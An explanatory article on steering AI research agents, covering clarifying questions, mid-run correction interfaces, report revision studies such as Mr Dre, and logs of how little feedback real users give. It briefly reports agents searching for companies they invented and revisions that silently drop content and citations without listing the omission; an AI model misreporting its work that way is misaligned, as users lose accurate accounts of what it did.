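Newer models do much better. By December 2026, the leading scores on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which apparently show the share of tasks solved, were 80 percent for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 77 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These are within the range that models reached in April when the tasks had nothing missing. Some of the progress seems to come from a change in the testing, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38 percent instead of 24.

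These scores may not carry over to research. The test's instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out. Each missing piece of information has one correct answer, and the agent fails the task without it. A research agent can produce a polished report without ever learning what the parent wanted, so nothing forces it to notice that information is missing. On the other hand, the agent that asked most often in the tests by Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which solves only about 10 percent of the HiL-Bench tasks. Agents built on newer models may well ask more often, but someone needs to test them on research questions.

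### Asking without stopping

An agent can often ask a question and keep working, although all these methods treat the two as alternatives. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that take their questions to the same busy person. Each agent can ask a question, look for the answer in existing records, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first.

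Looking for the answer becomes less promising with each failure. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance. At some point, the agent does better to ask the user than to search again. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) applies a similar idea before a research run. It trains a model to decide whether to check the user's saved history, ask a question or stop.

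In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because the person can reply while the work continues. The best choice also depends on what the other agents need, since they all share one person's time. Their method for coordinating questions reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules. The test cases were artificial, and the model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent knows its chances of finding one.

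This approach suits research because some searches are useful whatever the user answers. The parent's agent could send its question about laptops and keep reading the phone experiments, which the report needs either way. It would have to wait or guess only if it ran out of such work before the parent replied.

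## Redirecting an agent while it runs

An agent that pauses only when it has doubts won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. A user who sees the agent searching for melatonin can correct it without waiting for a question. The user needs to see what the agent is doing and be able to change it. An experiment with search engines in the 1990s tested how much each of these helps.

### Seeing the query and changing it

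In 1996, Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin compared three forms of relevance feedback with none, in an experiment described in *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (Koenemann, 1996). The 64 participants, all complete novices, searched 75,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles in two 20-minute tasks. A control group had no relevance feedback in either task, while the others used it in one, marking articles as relevant so that the system would add words to their query.

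| Version | What the user could do with the added words | Average rounds of searching |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The system added none | 8.2 |
| Hidden | Neither see nor change them | 7.7 |
| Visible | See them | 8.8 |
| Editable | See and edit them | 5.8 |

According to the textbook *Modern Information Retrieval* (Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, 1999), which summarizes the experiment, participants found much better results with relevance feedback than without it. The experiment measured precision among the top 5, 10, 30 and 100 articles. People with the editable version did significantly better than the control group and needed about 30 percent fewer rounds. Precision for the hidden and visible versions fell between that of the editable version and the control group.

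People who could see the added words but not change them needed the most rounds, perhaps because they noticed bad words and had to work around them. The difference between 7.7 and 8.8 rounds may also be due to chance, since the groups averaged only 16 people.

Other researchers had less success with relevance feedback. *Interface Techniques for Making Searching for Information More Effective*, by Belkin, reports that most other studies with real users had negative results. People tended to ignore the feature, and those who tried it weren't very pleased with the results. In later experiments by Belkin's group, people did better and were more satisfied when the system suggested words without first asking them to label anything. *Elicitation of Term Relevance Feedback*, by Kelly and Fu, tested three ways of suggesting words on 61 people. Words that people chose improved precision, but automatic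 pseudo-relevance feedback did better on recall.

Several of Koenemann and Belkin's participants said they preferred the "lazy" approach of picking from suggested words over thinking up their own. A research agent could offer a similar choice by listing the directions it plans to search next and letting the user cross some out, which a message such as "reading a webpage" doesn't allow.

### What the user can change

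Recent research agents let users change more than the words of a query. In *Enterprise Deep Research*, Salesforce's agent for business research, the user can change the agent's to-do list (Prabhakar, Ram and colleagues, 2025). The agent starts with three to five tasks, displays them and checks them off as it works. The user can type an instruction in plain language, such as "focus on peer-reviewed sources", and a language model then adds tasks, cancels tasks that no longer fit, or excludes certain terms from future queries. Tasks from the user's messages get a priority of 10, compared with 9 for tasks from the original question and 7 for gaps the agent finds itself.

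The original question is harder to change. The model updates the list under instructions to keep the research topic unchanged and never to prioritize anything that would lead away from it. This helps keep the research on topic, but it could frustrate a parent who has read the early findings and now cares more about laptops than phones.

Pan and colleagues designed InterDeepResearch to address complaints they had heard from frequent users. It displays the run as a graph that links each search to the pages it returned and the notes that use them. The user can trace a sentence in the notes back to its source, stop the agent at any time, and quote any part of the record in a message.

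In one demonstration, a recruiter wants a list of Chinese founders in one group of startups. She traces one name to its source and sees the agent is gathering names haphazardly, so she stops it and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later, she notices a series of failed page requests and finds the agent has been looking for companies it invented. She quotes the real list and tells the agent to follow it in order.

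*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets the user edit the agent's files directly. The agent writes its plan as a document, so the user can delete or rewrite a step without relying on a language model to interpret a message. The user can also reject a search result or ask the agent to explore it further. Editing the plan directly leaves less room for misunderstanding, but the user has to work out which step caused the problem and what should replace it. For this reason, Yang and Weng consider the system better suited to experts than to beginners.

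FootprintRAG lets the user edit the evidence before the agent summarizes it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FootprintRAG*, built it for researchers who have already collected a set of papers. The system searches the papers' text and figures with several versions of the question, and rates how well each item it finds supports the query. The user can remove weak items, restore items that narrowly missed the cut, or add others that the system suggests from the rest of the collection. It ranks these suggestions with a formula:

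score = α × similarity to the useful evidence + β × source diversity + γ × relevance to the query

Source diversity is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of items from the same paper already in the evidence. A passage from a new paper scores 1, and one from a paper that has already supplied three items scores 0.25. The user can adjust the three weights. If the parent's best evidence so far were a Norwegian survey, raising α would bring up more evidence like it, while raising β would favor passages from other studies.

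Editing the evidence can also redirect the search. In one case study, Liu and colleagues asked what AI tools for making charts are meant to achieve. Two lines of search led to the same benchmark, VisEval, and a summary at that point would have been mostly about benchmarks. They cut some of the VisEval passages, added passages on misleading charts and software failures, and changed the query to how such tools can detect and correct unreliable output. The next searches returned a wider range of evidence.

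### When a change takes effect

Enterprise Deep Research works in rounds. If the user sends a message during a round, it keeps working and reads the message when it reviews its progress at the end of the round. In 201 recorded runs, it averaged about seven rounds and 28 searches, or four searches per round, so it usually runs only a few more searches before reading a message. A message that arrives during a review isn't read until the next review. If there are several messages, a language model condenses them into one instruction, which could lose detail.

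ResearStudio instead holds all requests to the language models when the user presses pause, and the agent continues from the edited plan when the user resumes. This prevents more work in the wrong direction, but the agent also makes no progress during the pause.

Correcting an agent also means dealing with what it has already read. As the tests of BOUND showed, agents do better when the system removes the pages from an abandoned search. InterDeepResearch does part of this automatically. When the user sends a message, the system starts a new session and replaces the full text of most earlier material with pointers to it. It keeps the user's messages and the agent's progress summaries in full. If the parent interrupts to rule out melatonin, the system replaces the pages about it with pointers but keeps any progress summary that discusses it.

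In Enterprise Deep Research, each round adds its findings to a running summary. The user's message changes the tasks and queries that follow, and a final check is supposed to make sure that the report follows the user's instructions. Prabhakar and colleagues don't describe a step that removes earlier findings from the summary. FootprintRAG keeps unwanted findings out most reliably, since it writes the summary only from evidence that the user has confirmed.

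### What happened when people used these systems

| System | Participants | Task | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Deep Research | Number not reported | Complex analysis inside a company | 98% of tasks completed, satisfaction of 4.8 out of 5, 50% less time to reach an insight |
| InterDeepResearch | 15 frequent users of research agents | One task from a list, then one of their own | 4.40 out of 5 for steering, 4.80 for seeing the process, 4.47 for the research result |
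| ResearStudio | None | None | None |
| FootprintRAG | 10 researchers and graduate students | A summary of evidence from 16 papers, with 35 minutes to work | 4.4 to 4.9 out of 5 on five questions about its features |

These results show that people liked having control, but not that it improved their research. Neither InterDeepResearch nor FootprintRAG had a comparison group or scored the quality of the finished work. Prabhakar and colleagues don't explain what they compared the 50 percent time saving with, or how much of it came from steering. Enterprise Deep Research, InterDeepResearch and ResearStudio all ran standard benchmarks without human input. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't yet measured the benefit of human intervention.

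Participants also said that taking part made them trust the results more. One InterDeepResearch user felt confident that the report was truthful because their trust in the agent had grown during the work. This growing trust would be a good reason for confidence if the user had checked the important claims along the way, but the study didn't test whether the reports were accurate.

*Interaction as Intelligence* reports a user study of Deep Cognition, a research agent that users can interrupt and question as it reasons. On difficult research tasks, Deep Cognition improved task performance by 31.8 to 50.0 percentage points and scored up to 27.7 percent higher than a competing system for ease of collaboration. This is the best evidence that intervening during a run can improve the outcome. However, because the study compared two different systems, it can't separate the effect of the interruptions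 from the effect of a better agent. A stronger test would give people the same agent with and without the ability to interrupt.

This kind of control can involve a lot of work. FootprintRAG's logs recorded an average of 25.1 changes to the evidence, 8.7 to the search directions and 3.7 to the summary per participant. That is more than one action per minute, for a collection of only 16 papers. Each action was quick, but together they took up the participant's full attention. The study itself may have added to the work, since the researchers had asked participants to refine the evidence and had just taught them how.

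Watching for problems takes attention too. A typical complex task in ResearStudio takes about 25 steps over 20 minutes, or one step every 48 seconds. Yang and Weng warn that continuous monitoring can be mentally demanding, and they plan to add alerts for possible errors. Because agents send queries so quickly, non-expert users will probably do better checking the run once or twice than following every step.

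### Agents that run experiments

Google estimates that a wasted search costs a few cents at most. But some agents also choose hypotheses and run experiments, and a bad choice there can waste hours of computing or laboratory time. It makes sense for a scientist to think carefully about these choices even if the agent handles everything else.

Several systems therefore ask for human input mainly when the agent is choosing a direction. *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist* (2025) describes an agent for fluid mechanics experiments. The agent proposes five hypotheses, a researcher picks one, and the agent does the rest. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the scientist chooses or rewrites the hypothesis between rounds of research. Before deciding, the scientist can read the system's latest report and question other agents about the report, the code and the record of the run. The chosen hypothesis stays in the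 lead agent's conversation throughout the next round, which should help the agent keep track of it.

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) offers three levels of control. The scientist can review the goals and the analysis in each round, review only the analysis and decide whether to continue, or leave everything to the agent. Fixed points for feedback like these are much more common than being able to step in at any time. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, found that only a handful of systems allow flexible input while the agent is working.

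Agent Laboratory, which carries out machine learning projects and writes them up as papers, can run alone or with a human "co-pilot". In co-pilot mode, the agent stops after each stage, and a person either approves the work or sends it back with notes. After the literature review, for example, the person can tell the agent to include an important paper it missed.

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) shows why someone might want to take part. The agent wrote 15 papers without human help, and ten doctoral students reviewed three each. They gave the papers an average of 3.8 out of 10, while accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, average about 5.9. Automated reviewers gave the agent's papers 6.1. Since the agent uses automated reviews to decide whether a paper needs more work, it may stop working on a paper that a person would reject. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on the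 system, says that co-pilot mode can improve the quality of the research.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compared seven levels of human involvement on ten topics, using comments the researchers had scripted. In one case, the agent was comparing several methods of testing a predictive model. Working alone, it didn't check whether its experiment could distinguish the methods within the computing budget. An automatic check warned that some of the results were identical, but the agent still wrote a paper, which scored 4.0. The paper written with targeted human advice scored 8.0. The advice was to make sure the methods gave different results, keep the slowest one within the budget, and not report any measurements missing from the logs.

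Because the comments were scripted, this case shows how much good advice can help, but not whether a scientist would have noticed the problem in time. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a controlled study with a similar result, in which collaboration produced the best research and quality fell under full automation.

More human input isn't necessarily more useful. In AutoResearchClaw's step-by-step mode, the person responded more often than in any other mode, but mostly to approve what the agent had done. In co-pilot mode, the person responded less often but gave the most targeted feedback, at stages such as the literature review, hypothesis and experimental design.

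### Writing a correction that the agent can use

Suppose the parent typed only the original one-line question instead of the detailed brief. Five minutes into the run, the parent opens the progress display. The early searches were about phones and bedtimes, but the last three were "blue light melatonin suppression adolescents", "evening screen light body clock delay" and "smartphone brightness melatonin onset".

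The task list or latest progress summary is the best place to start, because it is shorter than the list of queries and shows what the agent plans to do next. A single odd query isn't a reason to step in, since agents often try another aspect of a topic and then move on. Here, three queries in a row have been about light. Suppose the task list also has two more tasks on the subject. If the display shows which page led the agent there, the parent can check whether that page gives a good reason for the change. If it doesn't, a correction is justified.

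A frustrated parent might write:

> This is getting too technical. Can you make it more practical?

The agent could reasonably respond by explaining melatonin in simpler words, or by looking for practical ways to reduce screen light. The message describes the parent's reaction but doesn't identify the problem. A more useful correction would be:

> Stop searching for the effects of screen light on melatonin, and leave out what you have already found about it. I am deciding whether to collect my children's phones at nine o'clock. Look for experiments in which teenagers gave up their phones at night and researchers recorded when they fell asleep. Keep the bedtime studies you have found.

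This tells the agent which topic to drop and what to do with the pages it has already read. The sentence about nine o'clock gives the reason, so the agent can also judge directions the parent hasn't thought of. The next sentence describes the evidence in words the agent can use directly in a query. The last sentence is there in case the agent treats the correction as a reason to start over and discards the good work. If the parent has only ten seconds, "Drop melatonin and find trials that took teenagers' phones away at night" covers the most important parts.

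Describing the evidence to look for is more helpful than naming a method. *ASI-Bench* (2026) tested AI systems on 60 research projects with different amounts of guidance. After the detailed instructions were removed, removing the method as well lowered the average score only from 29.10 to 26.62. The systems struggled mainly to turn a method into a complete procedure. The comparison is indirect because the guidance came before the run and the projects were much harder than the parent's question. But it suggests that "use experiments" will help less than explaining what the researchers should have changed and measured.

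Developers can encourage useful corrections by changing how they ask users for them. Belkin's group found that people typed much longer queries when a search page asked them to describe their information problem rather than enter a query. They were also more satisfied and needed fewer searches. A box labeled "What should the agent look for instead?" might produce better corrections than an unlabeled one.

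After sending the message, the parent should check the next few queries. These invented examples show what to look for:

| Queries after the vague correction | Queries after the specific correction |
|---|---|
| practical ways to reduce blue light before bed | trial removing smartphones at night adolescents sleep onset |
| do blue light glasses help teenagers sleep | bedroom phone ban teenagers school nights experiment |
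| best phone settings for sleep | parents collect phones bedtime adolescents sleep time |

An agent that works in rounds may finish its current searches first, so the parent should judge the correction by the next round. Those queries should no longer mention light or melatonin. They should look for experiments that removed phones, and still include "teenagers" or "adolescents". If neither the queries nor the task list has changed, the agent may not have processed the message. The parent can then stop the run, if the product allows it, and send the correction again.

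The parent should check on the agent again near the end of the run to see whether it has gone back to its old topic. It should also read the latest progress summary, if there is one. If the summary still has a long passage on melatonin, the agent may use that material in the report even though it has changed its searches.

An early correction is better than a late one. In the recorded runs of Enterprise Deep Research, the draft report grew most in the fourth and fifth rounds, by about 1,800 words compared with an average of 600 per round. A typical run has about seven rounds, so a user who waits until halfway through may find that the agent has already written much of the report on the wrong topic.

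## Correcting the agent after it has reported

A correction to a finished report can be more precise than an earlier one, but it can also do more damage, because many research agents can't edit a report and instead treat the correction as a new task. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how LangChain's agent plans and searches again, then writes a whole new report, with the old report and the user's comments as background. They report that OpenAI's and Google's agents also lack a built-in way to revise. Anything good in the first version is lost unless the agent copies it or finds it again. Questions before the run, which improved most reports in IDRBench, don't carry this risk because no report exists yet.

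### How much a revision breaks

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage with a test called Mr Dre. Five agents wrote reports on 266 questions from three existing collections. Each question came with a list of points that experts thought a good report should cover. The lists averaged between 13 and 26 points, depending on the collection. A language model graded the report on each point, giving 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none.

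The agent then received one of three messages. Content feedback asked for one point that the report had missed. Format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or more subheadings. The third message, self-reflection, said only, "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." After the revision, the researchers graded every point again and calculated two rates:

incorporation rate = requested points now fully covered / points requested

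break rate = covered points whose grade fell / points covered before, fully or partly

| Agent | Incorporation rate, content feedback | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, self-reflection | Change in coverage, content feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | −5.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% | −10.1 |
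| LangChain (GPT-4.1-mini) | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | −8.5 |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% | −5.0 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% | +0.3 |

The last column gives the average change across the three collections, on a 100-point scale. The agents nearly always added what the user wanted, but four of the five produced reports that covered less than before. The range of 16 to 28 percent for broken content in the paper's abstract matches the agents' averages across the three kinds of message. A user who asks for an addition should expect the higher rates in the content column.

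Format feedback affected coverage, though it shouldn't have. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about Palantir, a data analysis company, and the revision left out a whole paragraph. After content feedback, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 4 to 27 percentage points for the four agents that cite sources. One report on the DeepSeek language models went from 34 sources to 20 and lost the markers linking sentences to their sources.

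Some of the points marked as broken may be grading errors, since a language model can give the same passage different grades. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these points and agreed with about 96 percent of the grades. The table also suggests that such errors are a small part of the problem. With the same model grading both, LangChain's agent had a break rate of 8.5 percent after self-reflection and 38.6 percent after content feedback.

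These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Chen and colleagues could afford to test a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, on only ten questions. Its break rate after content feedback was 19.1 percent.

When agents revise a report in response to further feedback, they may undo earlier corrections. By the fourth version, the agents were still breaking roughly 20 to 30 percent of the points already covered with each revision. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90 percent of requests in its second version, but its fourth version satisfied only 66 percent of all requests made up to then.

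### One addition to a 60-point report

Suppose the parent's report fully covers 60 points, and the parent asks for one more, on whether teenagers follow phone rules. With a break rate of 30 percent, 60 × 0.30 = 18 points get worse. If the agent adds the new point and all 18 disappear, the revised report covers 60 − 18 + 1 = 43 points.

That is the worst case, because a broken point may be weakened rather than lost. For example, the first report might describe a trial's participants, method and result, while the second mentions only the result. If all 18 points fell from full to partial coverage, each would lose half a point, and the total would be 60 − 9 + 1 = 52. The parent would need nine successful additions to make up for the damage.

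The measured losses in coverage were smaller than this example suggests, partly because the lists in Mr Dre were shorter. On a list of 13 points, one successful addition can raise coverage by almost 8 percentage points. A single request can cause a greater loss in a long report.

### Fixes that partly worked

Chen and colleagues tried two fixes on 75 of the questions, with OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's message into an edit plan that listed each insertion, deletion or change, with the section and a short quotation to mark the place. The agent's instructions forbade any other edits. In the second, a separate language model with a search tool revised the report instead of the research agent.

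| After content feedback | No fix | Edit plan | Separate editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: break rate | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| OpenAI: change in coverage | −3.7 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| OpenAI: change in supported citations | −22.2 | −26.3 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu: break rate | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| DR Tulu: change in coverage | +0.6 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| DR Tulu: change in supported citations | −4.1 | +1.3 | −8.4 |

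Both fixes made the revised reports more complete than the originals, but neither reliably protected the citations. The citations ended up worse with the separate editor than with no fix. Neither fix helped much with format feedback, where the break rate stayed between 12 and 17 percent.

Some newer agents are designed to limit the damage. *ScaffoldAgent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores its evidence under the headings of an outline. When the user sends a follow-up request, the agent works out which headings the request affects, does new research only for those, and keeps the other sections. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes an agent in which one editor reads the whole draft and instructs others to revise single sections. Its developers warn that these local edits can still lose useful details, and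 they didn't test the agent with feedback from users.

A model can damage a document even when it is only editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models a series of edits, each followed by an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merge them again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After 20 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had damaged an average of 25 percent of the content. At least 80 percent of the damage came from occasional large failures, so several good revisions don't guarantee that the next will be safe.

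In the same tests, weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice. Giving four of the models tools to edit files directly didn't help. These tasks involved reorganizing whole documents, so adding a paragraph to a report should be safer. But *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem when models did the smaller job of fixing errors that stopped a document from being produced. Most successful repairs left the text intact, but between 13.6 and 18.5 percent, depending on the model, lost or changed a substantial part of it.

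### Advice about the search

A user can ask for a missing point only if they know it is missing. The parent may notice only that the report relies heavily on news articles, and write, "You relied on news. Look for trials." This feedback is about how the agent did its research, so the agent has to work out what to add.

Sabharwal and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on 50 research tasks, using LangChain's agent with three different models. After each report, a language model used the items the report had met and missed on a scoring list to infer what had gone wrong in the research. It then wrote up to three pieces of advice, without giving answers or naming documents to cite. The advice for a report on detecting deepfakes was to find specific detection methods, read the laws themselves, and measure how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. That report's score rose from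 50 to 79 out of 100.

| Model | Score of first report | Change after self-reflection | Change after one round of advice | Further change after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | +2.4 | +15.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | +0.1 | +11.4 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | −0.5 | +8.2 | +4.0 |

In the first round of advice, the agents met 35 to 40 percent of the items they had previously missed and stopped meeting 13 to 17 percent of those they had met. The 35 to 40 percent incorporation rate covers every missing item, so it is not directly comparable to the 90 percent in Mr Dre, which covers only the points that the user asked for.

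By the second round, the reports had fewer gaps to fill and more good material to lose. With GPT-4.1, the agent gained 219 items and lost 281. The reports that improved in this round had averaged 44.7 beforehand, while those that got worse had averaged 66.2. A second round therefore seems most worthwhile when the report is still poor. Part of this pattern may be chance, though, because a report with an unluckily low score tends to score higher next time.

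The agent's instructions were to keep everything in the old report that was still valid. But in the second round, GPT-4.1 kept only 27 percent of the cited pages and 2 percent of the five-word sequences. DeepSeek kept 54 percent of the pages and 27 percent of the sequences, and it lost only 9 percent of the items it had met. Its reports also grew from about 5,800 words to 10,200 over the two rounds, so some of its gain may come from writing more.

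Good advice doesn't help if the agent can't find the evidence. In a task about the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, the advice was to use quarterly filings instead of annual figures. The agent couldn't find the cash flow for one quarter, so several calculations failed. It also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one, and the score fell from 14 to 10.

### Content or search?

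Neither study compared the two kinds of feedback directly, but both tested LangChain's agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent broke 38.6 percent of the points it had covered after a request for content, and lost 14.5 percent of the items it had met after advice about the search. The lower figure doesn't show that search feedback is safer, because the two studies measured losses differently. Mr Dre counts a point as broken if its coverage drops from full to partial, while Sabharwal and colleagues graded each item only as met or not met.

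The advice about the search also covered several gaps at once, whereas the content message covered only one. When Chen and colleagues put more requests into a single message, the agents' break rates fell and their coverage rose. The apparent advantage of search feedback may therefore come from the number of requests rather than their focus on the search.

Until someone compares the two kinds of feedback directly, it makes sense to choose based on what the user knows. If the parent wants one missing fact, asking for it is clearer. If most of the report rests on news articles, advice about the search is better, because the agent needs to replace much of the report. In both studies, though, a language model wrote the feedback from the same list that the researchers used for scoring. A parent without such a list will probably give less useful advice.

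### Asking the agent to find its own mistakes

Telling an agent to reflect on its report takes no work from the user, but it is a poor substitute for feedback. In the tests by Sabharwal and colleagues, it changed scores by between −0.5 and +2.4 points. The agents did some extra work. DeepSeek, for example, ran 32 searches per task instead of 23, but it gained 199 items and lost 198. In Mr Dre, only LangChain's agent noticeably improved its coverage after reflecting, by 3.6 points. Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations in 68 percent of cases.

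*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 34 models revise their answers with and without feedback. It used 1,000 difficult problems, many from university and law exams, and passed an answer only if it met every item on a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5 percent at the first attempt and 31.3 percent after four chances to revise its answers unaided. It reached 75.8 percent when shown the checklist and 94.7 percent when told which items it had failed, so it could evidently fix most of its mistakes once it knew what they were. When models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they generally fixed what they were told about and made little progress on the rest.

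Newer models may be better at finding their own mistakes, but they still can't detect that a report is missing something the parent wanted and never mentioned, such as results for school nights.

### Revising the parent's report

Suppose the parent's report has a good section on bedtimes, a weak section that cites news articles, and no separate results for school nights. The evidence supports some parts of the following procedure better than others.

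1. Save the first report before asking for anything. This is common sense, but every later step depends on it.
2. Decide whether the problem needs a revision at all. For a small gap, the parent can ask for the missing passage by itself and paste it into the old report. No study here tested this, but it avoids a rewrite altogether. Changes in layout are also best made by hand, given how much content the agents lost when asked for them.
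3. Put all the requests into one message. Chen and colleagues tested this with simulated users, and it raised coverage and lowered break rates. It also means one rewrite instead of several.
4. Say where each change belongs and tell the agent to leave everything else alone. The edit plans in Mr Dre, which did this in detail, cut break rates by almost half. A general instruction to keep what is valid seems much weaker, since GPT-4.1 rewrote nearly everything despite having one. Whether a plan written by an ordinary user works as well is a guess.
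5. Compare the two versions. The experiments show why this matters, but they didn't test how well users do it. If the agent has edited the old text, a word processor's comparison tool will show the changes. If it has rewritten everything, the parent can list the old report's main findings and look for each in the new one, or have a language model do so. The parent should also check important figures and open the sources for the claims that matter most.
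6. Copy back anything valuable that has disappeared, or return to the first version if the new one is worse. *PatchWrite* (2026) automates a similar step for scientific manuscripts. It makes one small edit at a time, runs a mechanical check, and restores the last good version if the check fails. Its check is mainly whether the document still compiles, and an equivalent check for a research report would be harder to write.

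The parent's message might read:

> Make only these three changes. In the section on phone rules, replace the news articles with trials that took teenagers' phones away at night. At the end of that section, add what is known about whether teenagers keep to such rules. In the section on bedtimes, give the results for school nights separately. Leave all other text and citations exactly as they are, and list your changes after the report.

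The first request is about the search and the other two are about content. The parent can start checking from the list of changes but still needs to make the comparison, because an agent that drops a paragraph by accident probably won't list the omission.

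## How much steering people actually do

Every method described so far depends on somebody giving feedback. In the experiments somebody nearly always did, because the researchers had told a participant or a language model to respond. In real products nobody gives people that instruction, and logs show that most people give very little explicit feedback.

### Web search

In the 1990s, the search engine Excite offered the public relevance feedback through a "More Like This" link on each result, which started a search for similar pages. *Use of query reformulation and relevance feedback by Excite users* (Spink, Jansen and Ozmultu) analyzed 51,473 queries from 18,113 people on one day in March 1997. Excite recorded each click on the link as a query with no words, and the log has 2,543 of these, or 5 percent of all queries. But 946 came at the start of a session, when there were no results to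 click on, so they probably came from people pressing the search button with an empty box. That leaves at most 1,597 uses of the link (3.1 percent of queries), in about 4 percent of sessions.

In a sample of 191 sessions with more than one query, people asked for another page of results about five times as often as they clicked "More Like This". Spink, Wolfram and colleagues later analyzed over a million Excite queries and also found that people rarely used advanced features or modified their queries.

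The link may not have worked well enough for people to use it regularly. Spink, Jansen and Ozmultu counted a session as successful if the user stopped searching after clicking the link, and as unsuccessful if the user went back to exactly the same query. By this rule, 63 percent of the sessions succeeded, but the rule is generous because people also stop searching when they give up. *The Use of Relevance Feedback on the Web* (Jansen, Spink and Saracevic, 1999) suggests that even a 63 percent success rate was too low for most people to bother with the link. It also describes the people who used the link as more persistent than others, but no more sophisticated. Part of that difference in persistence comes from counting each click on the link as another query in the session.

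Google launched SearchWiki in November 2008, letting people add, remove and reorder search results and write notes on them. In March 2010 it replaced SearchWiki with stars, which let people mark pages to find again. Google (2010) said that people in its tests liked marking a site for later but didn't like changing the order of the results. eWeek's *Google Cans SearchWiki for Starred Search Results* called SearchWiki "little-used" and tedious, partly because some of its controls were at the bottom of the page. Google later removed the option to add a star from the results page, after bringing back a way to block sites, according to Search Engine Land's *You Can Hate (Block) But No Longer Love (Star) Google's Search Results*. Pages saved in Google Bookmarks still showed a star.

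People preferred starring search results to reordering them, although stars gave Google less detailed feedback. This may be because a star is useful to the person who clicks it, while reordering helps only someone who plans to run the same search again.

For some queries, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, displayed a clarifying question above the results, with two to five answers to click on. *MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) presents data on 414,362 such queries from September 2019. Bing had shown each question at least ten times, but only 17 percent of the questions received any clicks.

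That figure reflects whether a question received any clicks, not how many people answered it, so a question that one person in a thousand answered counts the same as one that everybody answered. The researchers also warn that their sample doesn't represent Bing's overall click rate. In a second set of questions from the same month, sampled differently, 53 percent received at least one click. The wording in the first set was also uninviting. About 95 percent of the questions consisted only of the phrase "select one to refine your search".

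*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) compared click rates across 74.6 million showings of clarifying questions. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" drew far more clicks than general ones such as "What would you like to know about [topic]?" People who typed a full question were 64 percent more likely to click than people who typed anything else, and click rates rose with query length. Users of research agents tend to type long questions, so they may be more willing to answer than the average Bing user.

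People also clicked about twice as often when a query had several aspects as when it had several meanings. The researchers suggest that one meaning usually dominates, so the top results already cover it and the user skips the question. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* similarly reports that engagement depends on the quality of the results and how hard the task seems. It also found that poor questions did harm, which gives people a good reason to ignore them.

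### Research tools

Asta, from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to a research agent. Its PaperFinder tool returns a ranked list of scientific papers with a short summary of each, and its ScholarQA tool takes about two minutes to write a report with citations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released logs of 258,935 queries to the two tools from February to August 2025 in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*.

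Users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to fewer than 2 percent of the results. They typically made one or two queries per session, and the median user made two queries in total. The counts per user are not entirely consistent. The paper reports in one passage that about 40 percent of users made at least two queries, but in another that users with several queries outnumbered those with one by two to one.

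These numbers are weaker evidence about steering than they seem. ScholarQA didn't accept follow-up questions, so users who wanted a change had to start again. PaperFinder accepted them, but Haddad and colleagues analyzed only the first query in each conversation and left follow-ups for a later study.

The closest thing to a correction in the logs is a query that nearly repeats an earlier one. About 19 percent of ScholarQA users and 15 percent of PaperFinder users submitted one, typically within 16 minutes of the original. Most of these queries made a small change, such as adding instructions about format or language. Some people also typed corrections into the feedback form, as if the tool would revise its report. One wrote, "I need to add a historical component," and another wanted bullet points.

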